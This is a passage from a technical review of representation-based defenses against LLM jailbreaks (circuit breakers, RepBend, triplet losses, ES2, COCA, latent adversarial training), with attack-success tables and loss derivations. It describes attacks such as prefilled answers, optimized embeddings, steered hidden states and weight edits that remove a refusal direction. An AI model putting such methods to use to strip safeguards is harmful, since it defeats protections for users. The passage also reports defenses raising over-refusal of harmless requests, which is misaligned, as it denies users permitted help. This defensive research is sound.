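Zou and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench requests, alone and under nine kinds of attack. Three of the attacks need more access than an ordinary chat user has. In one, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. In another, the attacker optimizes the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that a model normally looks up for each token), so the input isn't limited to real words. In the third, the attacker steers the hidden states while the model runs. The researchers also included R2D2, a Mistral model trained to resist automatically optimized prompts, for comparison. The table gives attack success rates in percent, except in the last row, which gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions over two turns.

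| Test | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RR | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 |
| Request rewritten repeatedly by another model | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 |
| Automatically optimized prompt | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Answer begun by the attacker | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 |
| Optimized input embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 |
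| Steered hidden states | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 | 30.7 |
| Average of all ten settings | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 |

R2D2 was the best of the Mistral models against the attack it had trained on and much weaker against most of the others. RR did not train on any attack but helped against all of them. R2D2's low MT-Bench score may not be entirely due to its defense, because that model had received only supervised fine-tuning.

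For Llama-3, the average depends heavily on the three attacks that need special access, which account for about two-thirds of the original model's total. Over the other seven settings, the average started much lower but still fell sharply, from 17.8% to 2.4%. The biggest gains were against attacks that get past the refusal and rely on the model to continue, as the theory predicts. Requests rewritten by another model remained comparatively effective, especially on Mistral, where nearly a quarter succeeded.

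General ability barely changed. Llama-3's average on six knowledge and reasoning tests went from 68.8 to 68.3, with the largest drop, 1.8 points, on a test of commonsense sentence completion. But its refusal rate on real WildChat requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

The researchers also reported results for Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling hidden states. The attack success rate was 0 in nine of the ten settings and 7.9% in the tenth, which used optimized input embeddings. Cygnet's MT-Bench score rose to 8.21 and its average on the six tests to 71.9. One model could therefore score well on both safety and ability, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from rerouting.

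Measurements inside the models support the proposed mechanism. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer about making a drug, the similarity between the two copies of Llama-3 fell sharply from layer 10 onwards, while the model was still reading the supplied text. It hardly changed at layer 5, which is below the layers used in the loss. The states also often became much longer, although the loss does not depend on their length. In a Mistral example with a disguised key word, the change came only after the model had begun to write. The researchers report that models under attack often start writing harmful content, then turn to meaningless text before revealing anything useful.

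### Which choices in the training mattered

To see what each part of the method contributed, Zou and colleagues retrained Llama-3 with parts removed or replaced and averaged the attack success rate over six settings. The full method gave 2.5%. Without the added harmful text that gets past refusals, the rate was 5.8%. Without refusals in the retain set, the rate fell to 0.6%, but general ability suffered. The published version therefore accepts a higher attack success rate to preserve more general ability.

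The form of the loss also mattered. On Llama-3, training with RMU's loss and its fixed random vector failed to converge. Pulling harmful states towards a new random vector at each step worked if all the vector's numbers were positive and failed if they were centered on 0. The version that worked had an attack success rate of 9.7% and the same MT-Bench score as RR. On Mistral, the RMU loss gave a lower attack success rate than RR (2.8% against 7.0%) but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5). RR's cosine loss seems to train more stably and preserve ability better, but it was not the safest on every model.

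RR's protection also depends on the training data. The researchers divided the harmful text into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. The Llama-3 models resisted attacks best in the category they were trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to the others better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. The Mistral models' protection carried over more evenly. These results qualify the claim that RR works regardless of the attack. A new way of asking for a familiar kind of harmful answer should lead the model into states that training has already moved, but a request for a new kind of harmful answer may not. Someone therefore still has to decide in advance which harms the training data should cover.

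### Moving the states or only watching them

Zou and colleagues also compared RR with a monitor that only reads the hidden states. Using the same training text, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network to classify the hidden state at each token of an answer. If either classifier flagged a single token as harmful, the system stopped the answer and substituted a refusal message. For a fair comparison, they set the threshold so that the classifiers wrongly stopped about as many harmless WildChat conversations as the RR model refused.

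| Average attack success over five settings | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| With linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| With small neural network as probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| With RR | 3.1% | 11.2% |

Monitoring the states with a probe achieved most of the reduction. On Mistral, the neural network probe did slightly better than RR against hand-written attacks and optimized embeddings. However, the attackers in this test did not know about the probe, whereas the optimized attacks on RR targeted the rerouted model directly. An attacker who could optimize against the probe would probably do better, so the table may understate RR's advantage. The probe also has a practical advantage, because its refusals are always readable.

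The comparison helps show how much the weights need to change, if at all. A company that serves a model from its own computers can run a probe on every answer, and users can't remove it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the probe out, so the case for building the protection into the weights is stronger for open models. The researchers note that the two methods can also work together.

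### Giving harmful states a common destination

RR leaves harmful states free to end up anywhere outside the region near their old direction. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, introduced a method called RepBend that tries to send them somewhere in particular. It uses three kinds of text: harmless requests with helpful answers, harmful requests with harmful answers, and harmful requests with refusals. The loss has four terms:

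L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β · C + γ · KL.

Here v_s is the difference between the trained and original models' states on safe text, which includes the refusals. The first term keeps this difference small. In the second term, v_u is the same difference on harmful answers, and the minus sign rewards making it large. C is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of the trained model's states on harmful requests, whether a refusal or a harmful answer follows. The last term is the KL divergence between the trained and original models' predictions on safe text.

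The formula's first term holds the states of refusals roughly where they were, and the third draws all the states for harmful requests together. Combined, they should move the states of harmful answers towards those of refusals, even though the formula doesn't specify a refusal direction. The researchers describe the outcome as a single "refusal-like" direction.

RepBend's third term can favor one state over another when its second term is the same for both. Suppose the state for a refusal stays at (−4, 3), and training could move the state for a harmful answer from (3, 4) to either (−8, 6) or (8, −6). Both are at right angles to the starting state, so RR's loss would be 0 for either. Both are also 11.2 away from it, so with α at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, RepBend's second term is −5.6 for either. But (−8, 6) points the same way as the refusal, with a similarity of 1, while (8,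 −6) points the opposite way, with a similarity of −1. With β at 0.1, the third term is −0.1 for (−8, 6) and +0.1 for (8, −6), so training favors the state that lines up with the refusal.

That small term was important, because setting β to 0 for Llama-3 sharply increased harmful responses. Any modest positive value restored safety, and the exact choice made little difference. Dropping the KL term made the model refuse more harmless prompts, while weighting the term too heavily made the model comply with more harmful requests.

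The distance term causes a different problem because it has no lower limit. If the harmful state moves from (3, 4) to (30, 40), the distance is 45 and the term is −22.5. At (300, 400) the term is −247.5, although the state still points in its original direction and RR's loss would still be 1. Training can keep lowering the total loss by making harmful states longer, and a large enough distance on harmful states can offset the added loss from damaging benign ones. Simko and colleagues note that because the term can decrease without limit, the four terms are hard to balance and the stopping point must be chosen carefully. Yousefpour and colleagues stopped after 300 steps for Mistral-7B and 450 for Llama-3-8B, following a search over learning rates, batch sizes, layers and loss weights. They acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to these settings.

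In the RepBend paper's own tests, the method lowered the average attack success rate over eight benchmarks from 60.6% to 3.2% for Mistral and from 34.0% to 3.1% for Llama-3. The tests also included RR models trained on the paper's own data and models trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes harmful answers less probable and has no loss on hidden states. The Llama-3 results are split into attacks that use only text and attacks that need access to the model's workings.

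| Llama-3-8B | Attack success, text only | Attack success, with access to the model | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered | Average on eight ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.1% | 67.2% | 92.0% | 67.1 |
| NPO | 1.1% | 26.5% | 43.2% | 66.7 |
| RR | 2.9% | 18.0% | 89.2% | 66.6 |
| RepBend | 3.0% | 3.3% | 89.2% | 65.9 |

The NPO model was the safest against text-only attacks, but it answered fewer than half of the harmless prompts. The two methods with a loss on hidden states kept nearly all of the model's helpfulness on those prompts, and they were as safe as each other against text-only attacks.

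One attack, optimized input embeddings, accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between RepBend's and RR's average attack success rates on Llama-3. It succeeded 41.7% of the time against RR and 3.3% against RepBend. On Mistral, RepBend's advantage was broader and included text-only attacks, which succeeded 3.5% of the time against it and 13.9% against RR. RepBend's low figure for embedding attacks on Llama-3 depends on how the embeddings are optimized. A different method succeeded on 39.1% of HarmBench requests against the RepBend version of Llama-3, compared with 58.4% against the original model.

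Yousefpour and colleagues also tested more directly whether the safety is superficial. Arditi and colleagues had shown that removing one direction can switch off refusal in many models, and the test used an attack from that work that edits the weights to weaken refusals. The attack succeeded on 80.3% of HarmBench requests against the original Llama-3, 76.9% against the NPO version, 33.8% against the RR model that Zou and colleagues had released, and 5.9% against RepBend. NPO's good results on text-only attacks evidently relied on the same mechanism as the original model's refusals. RR and RepBend had added something that remained when refusals were weakened, as their designers intended. An attacker who knew how either model worked might still look for a different edit.

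The researchers tried RepBend on two more models, adjusting only the learning rate and the number of steps. In Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate on WildGuardTest, a set of plain and disguised harmful requests, fell from 33.1% to 6.7%, and the model still answered 99.6% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. In the smaller Gemma2-2B, attack success fell from 28.7% to 1.3%, but the model answered only 82.8% of those harmless prompts, down from 98.8%. Scores on general ability hardly changed in either model, although Simko and colleagues later measured a large loss of arithmetic ability in the released RepBend version of Llama-3.

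RepBend also increased the distance between the states of harmful and harmless prompts, particularly in later layers. Yousefpour and colleagues suggest that the original model may not have separated the two kinds of prompt and that the new one does. This is doubtful, because simple probes already separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in ordinary chat models. A loss that rewards distance may make the state vectors for harmful prompts longer, which can increase the distance without adding any information about harm.

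### When the answer is nonsense

A user who gets a clear refusal knows that the model understood the request and declined it, and can then rephrase, explain the purpose or look elsewhere. A string of repeated syllables looks like a software fault. This may not matter if the user wanted harmful instructions, but it matters when the model mistakes a benign question for a harmful one. A student who asked about the harmful effects of meth on the human body would find a refusal annoying, but would have no idea what went wrong if the answer were nonsense. Simko and colleagues warn of this risk for methods of this kind, including their own, and add that incoherent behavior could itself cause harm in critical settings.

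RR's designers meant models to produce nonsense only as a last resort, after ordinary refusal had failed. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* that models trained with RR sometimes responded with nonsense to plain harmful requests, with no attack involved. They applied RR to four chat models and had a language model rate how clear and well written the answers to such requests were. Before RR, all four models scored close to 100 out of 100. The safety score in the table covers twelve kinds of attack, and higher is better.

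| Model | Fluency before RR | Fluency after RR | Safety before RR | Safety after RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 100.0 | 0.9 | 53.9 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100.0 | 3.3 | 56.2 | 87.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.8 | 1.9 | 53.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 67.5 | 74.3 |

When RR made a model much safer, it also replaced nearly every readable answer to a harmful request with nonsense, and safety improved only a little when the answers stayed readable. The damage could extend to harmless text. Gemma-2-9B's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 81.1 to 35.0, although its MMLU score barely moved. Assogba and colleagues trained for 500 steps, more than three times as many as Zou and colleagues, because shorter runs had not worked well enough on these models. The longer training may have caused some of the damage, but the results at least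 show that the original settings do not transfer easily.

RepBend seems to produce nonsense less often than RR. Yousefpour and colleagues found garbled answers to only 3 of 320 HarmBench prompts with Llama-3. They found more with Mistral, perhaps because a model that starts out less safe needs a larger change. They also found more under attacks with access to the model's workings. When they forced the Llama-3 version to begin a harmful answer, it continued with random, low-probability tokens. Giving harmful states a common destination may therefore help the model refuse a plain request coherently, while an answer already under way still breaks down. Differences in the models and training data prevent a direct comparison with the results for RR.

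Garbled answers also complicate the measurements, because the same answer can count as a success for the defense under one grader and a failure under another. A grader that looks for usable content counts a garbled answer as safe, while a search for phrases such as "I can't" does not count it as a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore also checked the RR models' answers for improbable text when they measured refusals on WildChat. Simko and colleagues observed that HarmBench's automated judge tends to call an answer harmful if its first words comply, even when the rest is meaningless.

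A developer could remove much of the inconvenience by detecting when the output breaks down and replacing the nonsense with a message. Zou and colleagues suggest detecting this with a probe, since rerouted states are easy to recognize. The user would then see an ordinary refusal, though partway through an answer. This works only where the developer controls the software around the model, and there a probe on an unmodified model already provides much of the same protection.

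## Experiments that separate harmful prompts from benign ones

RR moves the hidden states of harmful text away from their original positions, and RepBend also draws them together. Neither loss compares harmful states with benign ones, so a harmful state could move far and still end up next to a benign one. Several later methods include the distance between the two groups in the training objective.

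### Four requirements for the new states

Simko and colleagues began with four requirements for the hidden states after training. The state for a benign text should stay close to the original model's state. The state for a harmful text should move far from the original one, because the old harmful states would otherwise keep their harmful effect. Harmful states should also lie far from benign ones, so that the model can tell them apart. Fourth, harmful states should lie close to one another. If a request about robbery and a request about drugs produce nearly the same state, the later layers can't produce a detailed answer to either, and the researchers expect uniform replies such as refusals or warnings. RR's loss covers the first two requirements, and RepBend's covers those and the fourth.

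To cover all four, the researchers adapted the triplet loss, which others had developed for face recognition. In that setting, a triplet consists of a photo, a second photo of the same person and a photo of someone else. The loss is zero only if the first photo's state is closer to the second's than to the third's by at least a chosen margin. For harmful text, the new version is

L_harm = ReLU( d(h′, m) − d(h′, h) + M_h ),

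where h′ is the state in the trained copy of the model, h is the state in the frozen copy, d is a distance and M_h is the margin. The common target m is the mean of the trained copy's harmful states in the current batch. Suppose a harmful state is 2 away from this mean and 5 away from its old position, and the margin is 4. The loss is then 2 − 5 + 4 = 1. If training moves the state one unit further from its old position while keeping it 2 away from the mean, the loss falls to 0 and the pressure stops.

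For benign text, the loss compares how far a state has drifted with how far it is from the harmful group:

L_benign = ReLU( d(b, b′) − d(b′, m) + M_b ).

Here b and b′ are the old and new states of a benign text. The total loss is α · L_benign + β · L_harm + γ · KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and trained models' predictions on benign text.

The KL term is important because the benign loss tolerates drift. For example, if a benign state has drifted by 1 and is 6 away from the harmful mean, and the margin is 4, the loss is 0 because 1 − 6 + 4 is negative. The loss would still be 0 if the state drifted by another unit while staying 6 away from the harmful mean. RR's retain loss would penalize any such drift. Simko and colleagues accept it because, in their view, benign states need not stay exactly the same as long as the model's most probable next tokens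 do. They gave the KL term the largest weight, 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the benign loss and 0.4 for the harmful loss.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for 1,100 steps on 10,000 benign conversations from UltraChat and 10,000 harmful examples, including disguised requests. The losses used hidden states from layers 20 to 31. The distance d was an even mixture of L2 distance and cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The margins were 500 for benign text and 1,500 for harmful text. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so meeting these margins must depend almost entirely on L2 distance. Training can therefore satisfy the loss partly by making harmful hidden states longer, as it can under RepBend.

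### How the older losses fit in

Simko and colleagues prove that RR's loss is a special case of theirs. In the benign loss, set the distance to the harmful mean and the margin to 0, and use squared L2 distance for the drift. That leaves an ordinary retain loss. In the harmful loss, set the distance to the mean to 0, measure the distance from the old state by cosine, and set the margin to 1. The result is

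ReLU( 0 − (1 − cos(h, h′)) + 1 ) = ReLU( cos(h, h′) ),

which is RR's harmful term. A state with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to its old self has a cosine distance of 0.4, and 0 − 0.4 + 1 gives the same loss of 0.6 as before.

The proof for RepBend leaves out its KL term and needs two more steps. RepBend rewards a high average similarity C between all pairs of harmful states, while the triplet loss rewards closeness to their mean. If n states all have length 1 and their mean is μ, then

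C = (n‖μ‖² − 1) / (n − 1).

For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. Their mean, (0.8, 0.4), has a squared length of 0.8, and (2 × 0.8 − 1) / 1 is also 0.6. The average similarity of the states to their mean is ‖μ‖, so it rises and falls with C, but not in proportion. RepBend is therefore a special case in what it rewards but not in the exact size of the loss.

The other step in the proof adds a huge margin inside the ReLU, which would otherwise cut off RepBend's unbounded distance term at 0. The margin keeps the expression positive, so training can keep pushing harmful states away. A finite margin provides the stopping point that RepBend's developers had to find by trial. This is a practical advantage of the triplet loss, but the proof doesn't show that the added separation makes a model safer.

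In the triplet method, neither the harmful nor the benign loss requires the common target to lead to a refusal. The target is the average of the harmful states, and it moves as they move. RepBend instead draws harmful states towards those of refusals.

### Training on harder examples

RR's developers removed the request from some training examples so that a model that normally refuses would enter the hidden states that produce harmful answers. Simko and colleagues instead perturbed the model's hidden states during training so that it would comply with harmful requests, then applied the triplet loss to the resulting states. They call these states adversarial hard negatives, meaning harmful examples that closely resemble benign ones.

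A small trainable module inserted at a randomly chosen layer produced the disturbance. The researchers replaced the module every 30 steps and kept adjusting it in between, so the model was trained on disturbances at many layers. The disturbed states made up 30% of the harmful examples, and the rest were ordinary harmful states. Training Llama-3-8B took up to 12 hours on one processor, compared with 20 minutes for RR, and the researchers warn that the training time may limit the method's use on much larger models.

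### Which parts of the loss helped

To find out what each part contributed, the researchers trained four versions of Llama-3-8B, adding one part at a time. They attacked each version with automatically optimized prompts and with optimized input embeddings. For the embedding attack, they used six settings and kept the most harmful answer to each request. In the table, an answer counts as a successful attack if the StrongREJECT grader scored it above 0.5 out of 1.

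| Version of Llama-3-8B | Attack success, optimized embeddings | Attack success, optimized prompts | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.2% | 18.8% | 75.4 |
| Harmful states moved from old positions | 22.0% | 2.9% | 74.8 |
| Also drawn together | 7.3% | 1.4% | 73.8 |
| Also separated from benign states | 12.2% | 0.0% | 74.3 |
| Also trained on hard negatives | 4.9% | 0.0% | 74.9 |

Most of the improvement came from moving harmful states away from their old positions, which is RR's original idea. Drawing harmful states closer together helped further. The term that separates them from benign states, the main innovation of the triplet loss, had no clear effect. The embedding attacks covered only 41 requests, so 7.3% and 12.2% mean three and five successes, and the difference on optimized prompts is a single request.

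Simko and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the separating term is important. Scores from HarmBench's judge offer some support, at 78.0% for the embedding attacks without the term and 65.9% with it, but this judge tends to count some garbled answers as harmful. The gain from hard negatives is also small, and it did not hold for a stronger kind of optimized prompt, which succeeded on 40.0% of requests against the original model, none against the full triplet version and 2.5% against the version with hard negatives.

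The full triplet version resisted the same attacks better than the released RR and RepBend models. Protection was much weaker on Mistral-7B, where embedding attacks still succeeded on 34.1% of requests, down from 92.7%. The researchers suggest that other models may need different settings.

General ability, as measured by MMLU, hardly changed. Llama-3's score went from 63.7 to 63.9, and Mistral's stayed at 59.0. However, the researchers did not test whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests. Their benign data was ordinary conversation, and a loss that pushes benign and harmful states apart has to put borderline prompts on one side or the other. A question about the harmful effects of meth could easily be grouped with the harmful prompts without affecting either model's MMLU score.

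### Does the change carry over to unfamiliar wording?

Attackers sometimes disguise a request by translating it or capitalizing letters at random. To check whether training also moved the states of such variants, Simko and colleagues devised a measure called the mean minimum distance ratio (MMDR). They took 159 HarmBench requests with harmful answers, translated each pair into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Ukrainian, and made five more versions with random capitals. For each request i with variants a, they computed

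MMDR = average over i of the smallest value over a of [ d(h′ₐ, hₐ) / d(h′ᵢ, hᵢ) ].

The ratio divides how far training moved a variant's state by how far it moved the original's. If the original moved by 10 and three variants moved by 9, 8 and 6, the ratios are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The measure uses only the lowest, 0.6, because an attacker needs just one variant that works. The researchers averaged these lowest ratios over all requests and layers. A value near 1 means that training moved even the least affected variant about as far as the original.

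| Method | MMDR by L2 distance | MMDR by cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| RepBend | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Full triplet | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Full triplet with hard negatives | 0.80 | 0.70 |

RR generalized least well to random capitals. On those variants alone, its ratio by L2 distance was 0.76, compared with 0.92 for the full triplet. The separating term again added little. Without it, the triplet loss scored 0.78 by L2 distance and 0.64 by cosine.

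MMDR measures the movement of hidden states, which is only indirectly related to safety. A method that moved every hidden state by the same amount, including those for harmless text, would score a perfect 1. A high ratio also does not show that the model refuses the translated request. It is best read as a check that the effect of training is not limited to the particular wording of its examples.

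### Embedding Space Separation

In *Enhancing Safety of Large Language Models via Embedding Space Separation*, Zhao, Wang and Shen (2026) present ES2, a method that fine-tunes a model to enlarge the distance between the states of harmful and safe requests. In many models, a flat boundary separates the two groups, and attackers with access to a model's workings can exploit this by pushing a harmful request's state towards the safe side. A larger distance makes this harder. For example, a push of 4 units takes a harmful state across the boundary if it starts 3 units away, but not if training has moved it to 9 units away.

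ES2 also includes a KL term that keeps the trained model's predictions on harmless inputs close to the original model's. The term does not constrain hidden states directly, so the states for harmless inputs can also move as long as the predictions stay similar. Zhao, Wang and Shen tested several open models and report substantially better safety with comparable general ability.

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a 100% defense rate for Zhao, Wang and Shen's method on plain harmful requests and against four kinds of attack. The rate is 80% against a fifth attack, SCAV, which shifts hidden states in the way that motivated ES2. The listing does not name the model, and the scores come from matching keywords in the answers. The figures are hard to interpret without a measure of over-refusal.

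Greater distance from the boundary helps most when something restricts how far an attacker can push a hidden state. An attacker who can only choose words may be unable to push it very far. An attacker who can alter hidden states directly can often push harder, and a push of 10 units would cross the boundary even after training.

### Separating concepts through written reasoning

The triplet method and ES2 change the hidden states directly, whereas Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, change the training text to try to make harmful and benign states easier to separate. They start from methods that locate a harmful concept in a model's hidden states and remove it. They argue that if a method has found the concept itself, the model should withstand unfamiliar attacks as well as those resembling its training data.

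Removing a harmful concept without damaging benign behavior is feasible in a linear setting but not in general. For example, suppose harmful requests have the states (3, 1) and (3, 2), and benign ones have (0, 1) and (0, 2). Setting the first number to 0 makes the two groups identical and leaves the benign states unchanged. Now suppose harmful requests have (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and benign ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a request is harmful when its two numbers have the same sign. Setting the first number to 0 still makes the groups identical, but it also changes both benign states. No single straight line separates these groups, and because they have the same mean, the difference between their means is zero and gives no direction to remove.

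Yang and colleagues' remedy, COCA ("concept concentration"), rewrites the training answers to include explicit reasoning. The model learns to identify the potentially unsafe concept in a request, judge whether it is harmful and then respond. For "How to kill a python process", the model might reason that the request is about stopping a computer program, judge this harmless and answer. Yang and colleagues report that this training simplifies the boundary between harmful and benign states, so that linear methods can remove harmful concepts more effectively. In experiments with several such methods and model architectures, COCA significantly reduced the success of both familiar and unfamiliar attacks, while performance on mathematics and code generation remained strong.

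*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) independently supports the idea that reasoning makes hidden states easier to separate. It found that separation became more pronounced when prompts called for structured reasoning, even if the surface content stayed the same. But COCA's effect also has a less interesting possible explanation. Once a model has written that a request is harmful, any later hidden state can encode that verdict because it is part of the text the model is processing. The states may then separate perfectly by verdict even when the verdict is wrong, so an attack that misleads the reasoning would place a harmful request among the benign ones.

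Training on reasoning can also move states that developers would prefer to leave alone. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) fitted a linear boundary between safety-critical prompts and ordinary reasoning prompts in Qwen3-32B, then measured the distance from the boundary to the center of each group. One variant of the paper's own training method increased the distance on the safety side by 4.99 and reduced it on the reasoning side by 0.68. Another method, SafeChain, increased the safety distance by only 0.38 and reduced the reasoning distance by 5.26, a change that measuring only the safety prompts would miss.

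### What a greater distance shows

Harmful and benign prompts are already easy to separate in models that haven't been trained with any of these methods. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested probes on three base models with no safety training and on the chat models built from them. The probes scored a random harmful prompt above a random benign one 90.7–94.4% of the time in the base models and 94.6–97.6% of the time in the chat models. Safety training had added little to a distinction that the models learned in pretraining. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also has minimal effect on its internal representation of harmfulness, so a lack of separation can't be the main reason such models comply.

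Even these figures may overstate how well models recognize harm, because the two sets of prompts often differ in other ways. The post *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* notes that a probe's high score may reflect differences between datasets that a network picks up even before training. Separation also depends on the choice of benign prompts. *TERM* (2026) compared three sets of harmful requests with the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and with a set of harmless instructions. Separation from the arithmetic problems was high across broad ranges of layers, but separation from the harmless instructions was lower in many of those layers. Researchers who claim that a method separates harmful prompts from harmless ones should therefore show that it separates harmful requests from borderline ones.

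The distance between group means also doesn't determine how well the groups can be separated. Suppose that, along some direction, benign states lie at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and harmful ones at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The means are only 1 apart, but a threshold of 1.5 separates the groups perfectly. If benign states lie at −10, 0 and 10 and harmful ones at −5, 5 and 15, the means are 5 apart, but no threshold separates the groups perfectly. Multiplying every state by 10 would make both distances ten times larger without making either pair of groups easier or harder to separate. Models such as Llama rescale each state before a layer processes it, so extra length alone gives the next layer no new information. Length doesn't explain all of the existing separation, because *Skin-Deep* (2026) still found it after scaling all the states to the same length.

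Some evidence links greater separation between representations of harmful and benign prompts with safety. In Jain and colleagues' experiments with an artificial language, stronger versions of the same training, such as DPO at a higher learning rate, separated safe and unsafe inputs further. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* argues that common alignment methods work by estimating how far apart safe and unsafe distributions are, which would explain why separation appears after such training. It reports that training on pairs of compliant answers and refusals gives stronger separation and better safety than training on standard preference data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* found that attacks succeed more often in languages where separation is weaker.

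These patterns don't show that distance causes safety, since better training could produce both. A short distance between group centers also doesn't prove that the groups can't be divided, as the example with means 1 apart shows. *DeepSight* (2026) nevertheless infers that the harmful and safe states of Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct overlap so much that no boundary, straight or curved, can divide them. Its evidence is that the model had a very low separation score, 1.89, and that attacks on one benchmark succeeded 26.7% of the time.

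The distance between hidden states can also fail to predict how a model behaves. *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its hidden states could move from those of the safe original. Between steps 120 and 480, the average movement stayed at about 35, but the model's harmfulness score rose from 12 to 59 because other hidden states within the same distance produced harmful answers. A model can also represent harmful and benign prompts distinctly without its refusals depending on that difference. In *Skin-Deep*, the chat model Starling separated the two kinds of prompts well, but the directions that separated them overlapped only weakly with its refusal direction.

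Greater separation could still help if it applied to the prompts that currently fool a model. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the model's states for such prompts resembled its states for safe inputs. Hard negatives are an attempt to move those states during training. The useful measurement would then be the distance between disguised harmful requests and borderline harmless ones, since plain harmful requests were already far from everyday chat.

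A cleaner separation between harmful and benign prompts may even help an attacker. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) points out that the linear structure developers use to steer a model can also help others get around its safety training. If training concentrates harmfulness into one direction, anyone with the model's weights can find that direction and remove it.

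*HARC* proposes instead that models lack a reliable connection between recognizing harm and refusing. Its loss penalizes the model when the state for a harmful prompt does not point far enough along both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. It applies the same penalty to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that the connection holds after the answer has begun. The aim is for activating either direction to trigger a refusal, so that an attacker would have to suppress both. This may also move harmful states further from benign ones, but the loss does not directly reward that distance.

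## Experiments that disturb hidden states while teaching refusal

Representation rerouting and the methods that followed it use a loss that specifies where the hidden state for a harmful text should or shouldn't be. The later layers then turn that state into an answer, which is sometimes nonsense. A third family of methods trains the model on ordinary written refusals without specifying its hidden states, but damages those states during training. A model that can refuse despite the damage should depend less on any single internal signal.

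This approach benefits users because the model practises readable refusals throughout. Its weakness is that any internal arrangement that still produces a refusal gives a low loss, so the model might develop a second signal for refusal, or it might just strengthen the old one or restore it in a later layer.

### Searching for the worst small change

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the objective behind this family in one line:

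min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L( g_θ( f_θ(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ).

Here xᵢ is a request and yᵢ is the desired answer, which in safety training is a refusal. The function f_θ is the part of the network up to a chosen layer, g_θ is the rest, and θ is the model's weights. The trainer adds a disturbance δᵢ, of length at most ε, to the hidden states between the two parts. The loss L is high when the desired answer is improbable. The inner maximum is over disturbances, and it is reached at the one that makes the refusal least probable. For the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts the weights to make the refusal probable despite that disturbance.

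Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and its score is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to refuse. The state (3, 4) scores 5. If δ can have a length of at most ε = 1, the worst disturbance is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves the state to (2.4, 3.2) and lowers the score to 4. The model then has to learn to refuse from (2.4, 3.2) as well. Real networks are more complicated, so the trainer searches for the worst disturbance in small steps, changing δ in whatever direction raises the loss and shortening it whenever its length exceeds ε.

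Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs a model's hidden states during training. Earlier researchers had used it mainly on image classifiers. Casper and colleagues wanted to prevent failures that developers hadn't foreseen, rather than resist attackers who can edit hidden states. They reasoned that a disturbance inside the network might trigger such a failure even if nobody had found an input that did. The disturbance can also produce states that no real text would, so some of the training may guard against impossible situations.

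In tests on image classification, text classification and text generation, latent adversarial training (LAT) usually improved both ordinary performance and resistance to new attacks more than training on disturbed inputs did. But in some settings, both kinds of training made a language model more susceptible to a trojan, a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted in it.

### Aiming the disturbance at a harmful answer

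The original version of LAT makes the desired answer improbable without specifying what should replace it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead search for the disturbance that makes a particular harmful answer ỹᵢ most probable:

min_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L( g_θ( f_θ(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), ỹᵢ ).

They then train the model to refuse under that disturbance. Each training example has a harmful request, a harmful answer used to search for the disturbance, and a refusal used to train the model. Because the two answers differ, the trainer disturbs only the request's tokens. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, they disturbed the hidden states at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit for each layer. Also training on ordinary conversations, using either imitation or a KL term, helped preserve the model's general behavior.

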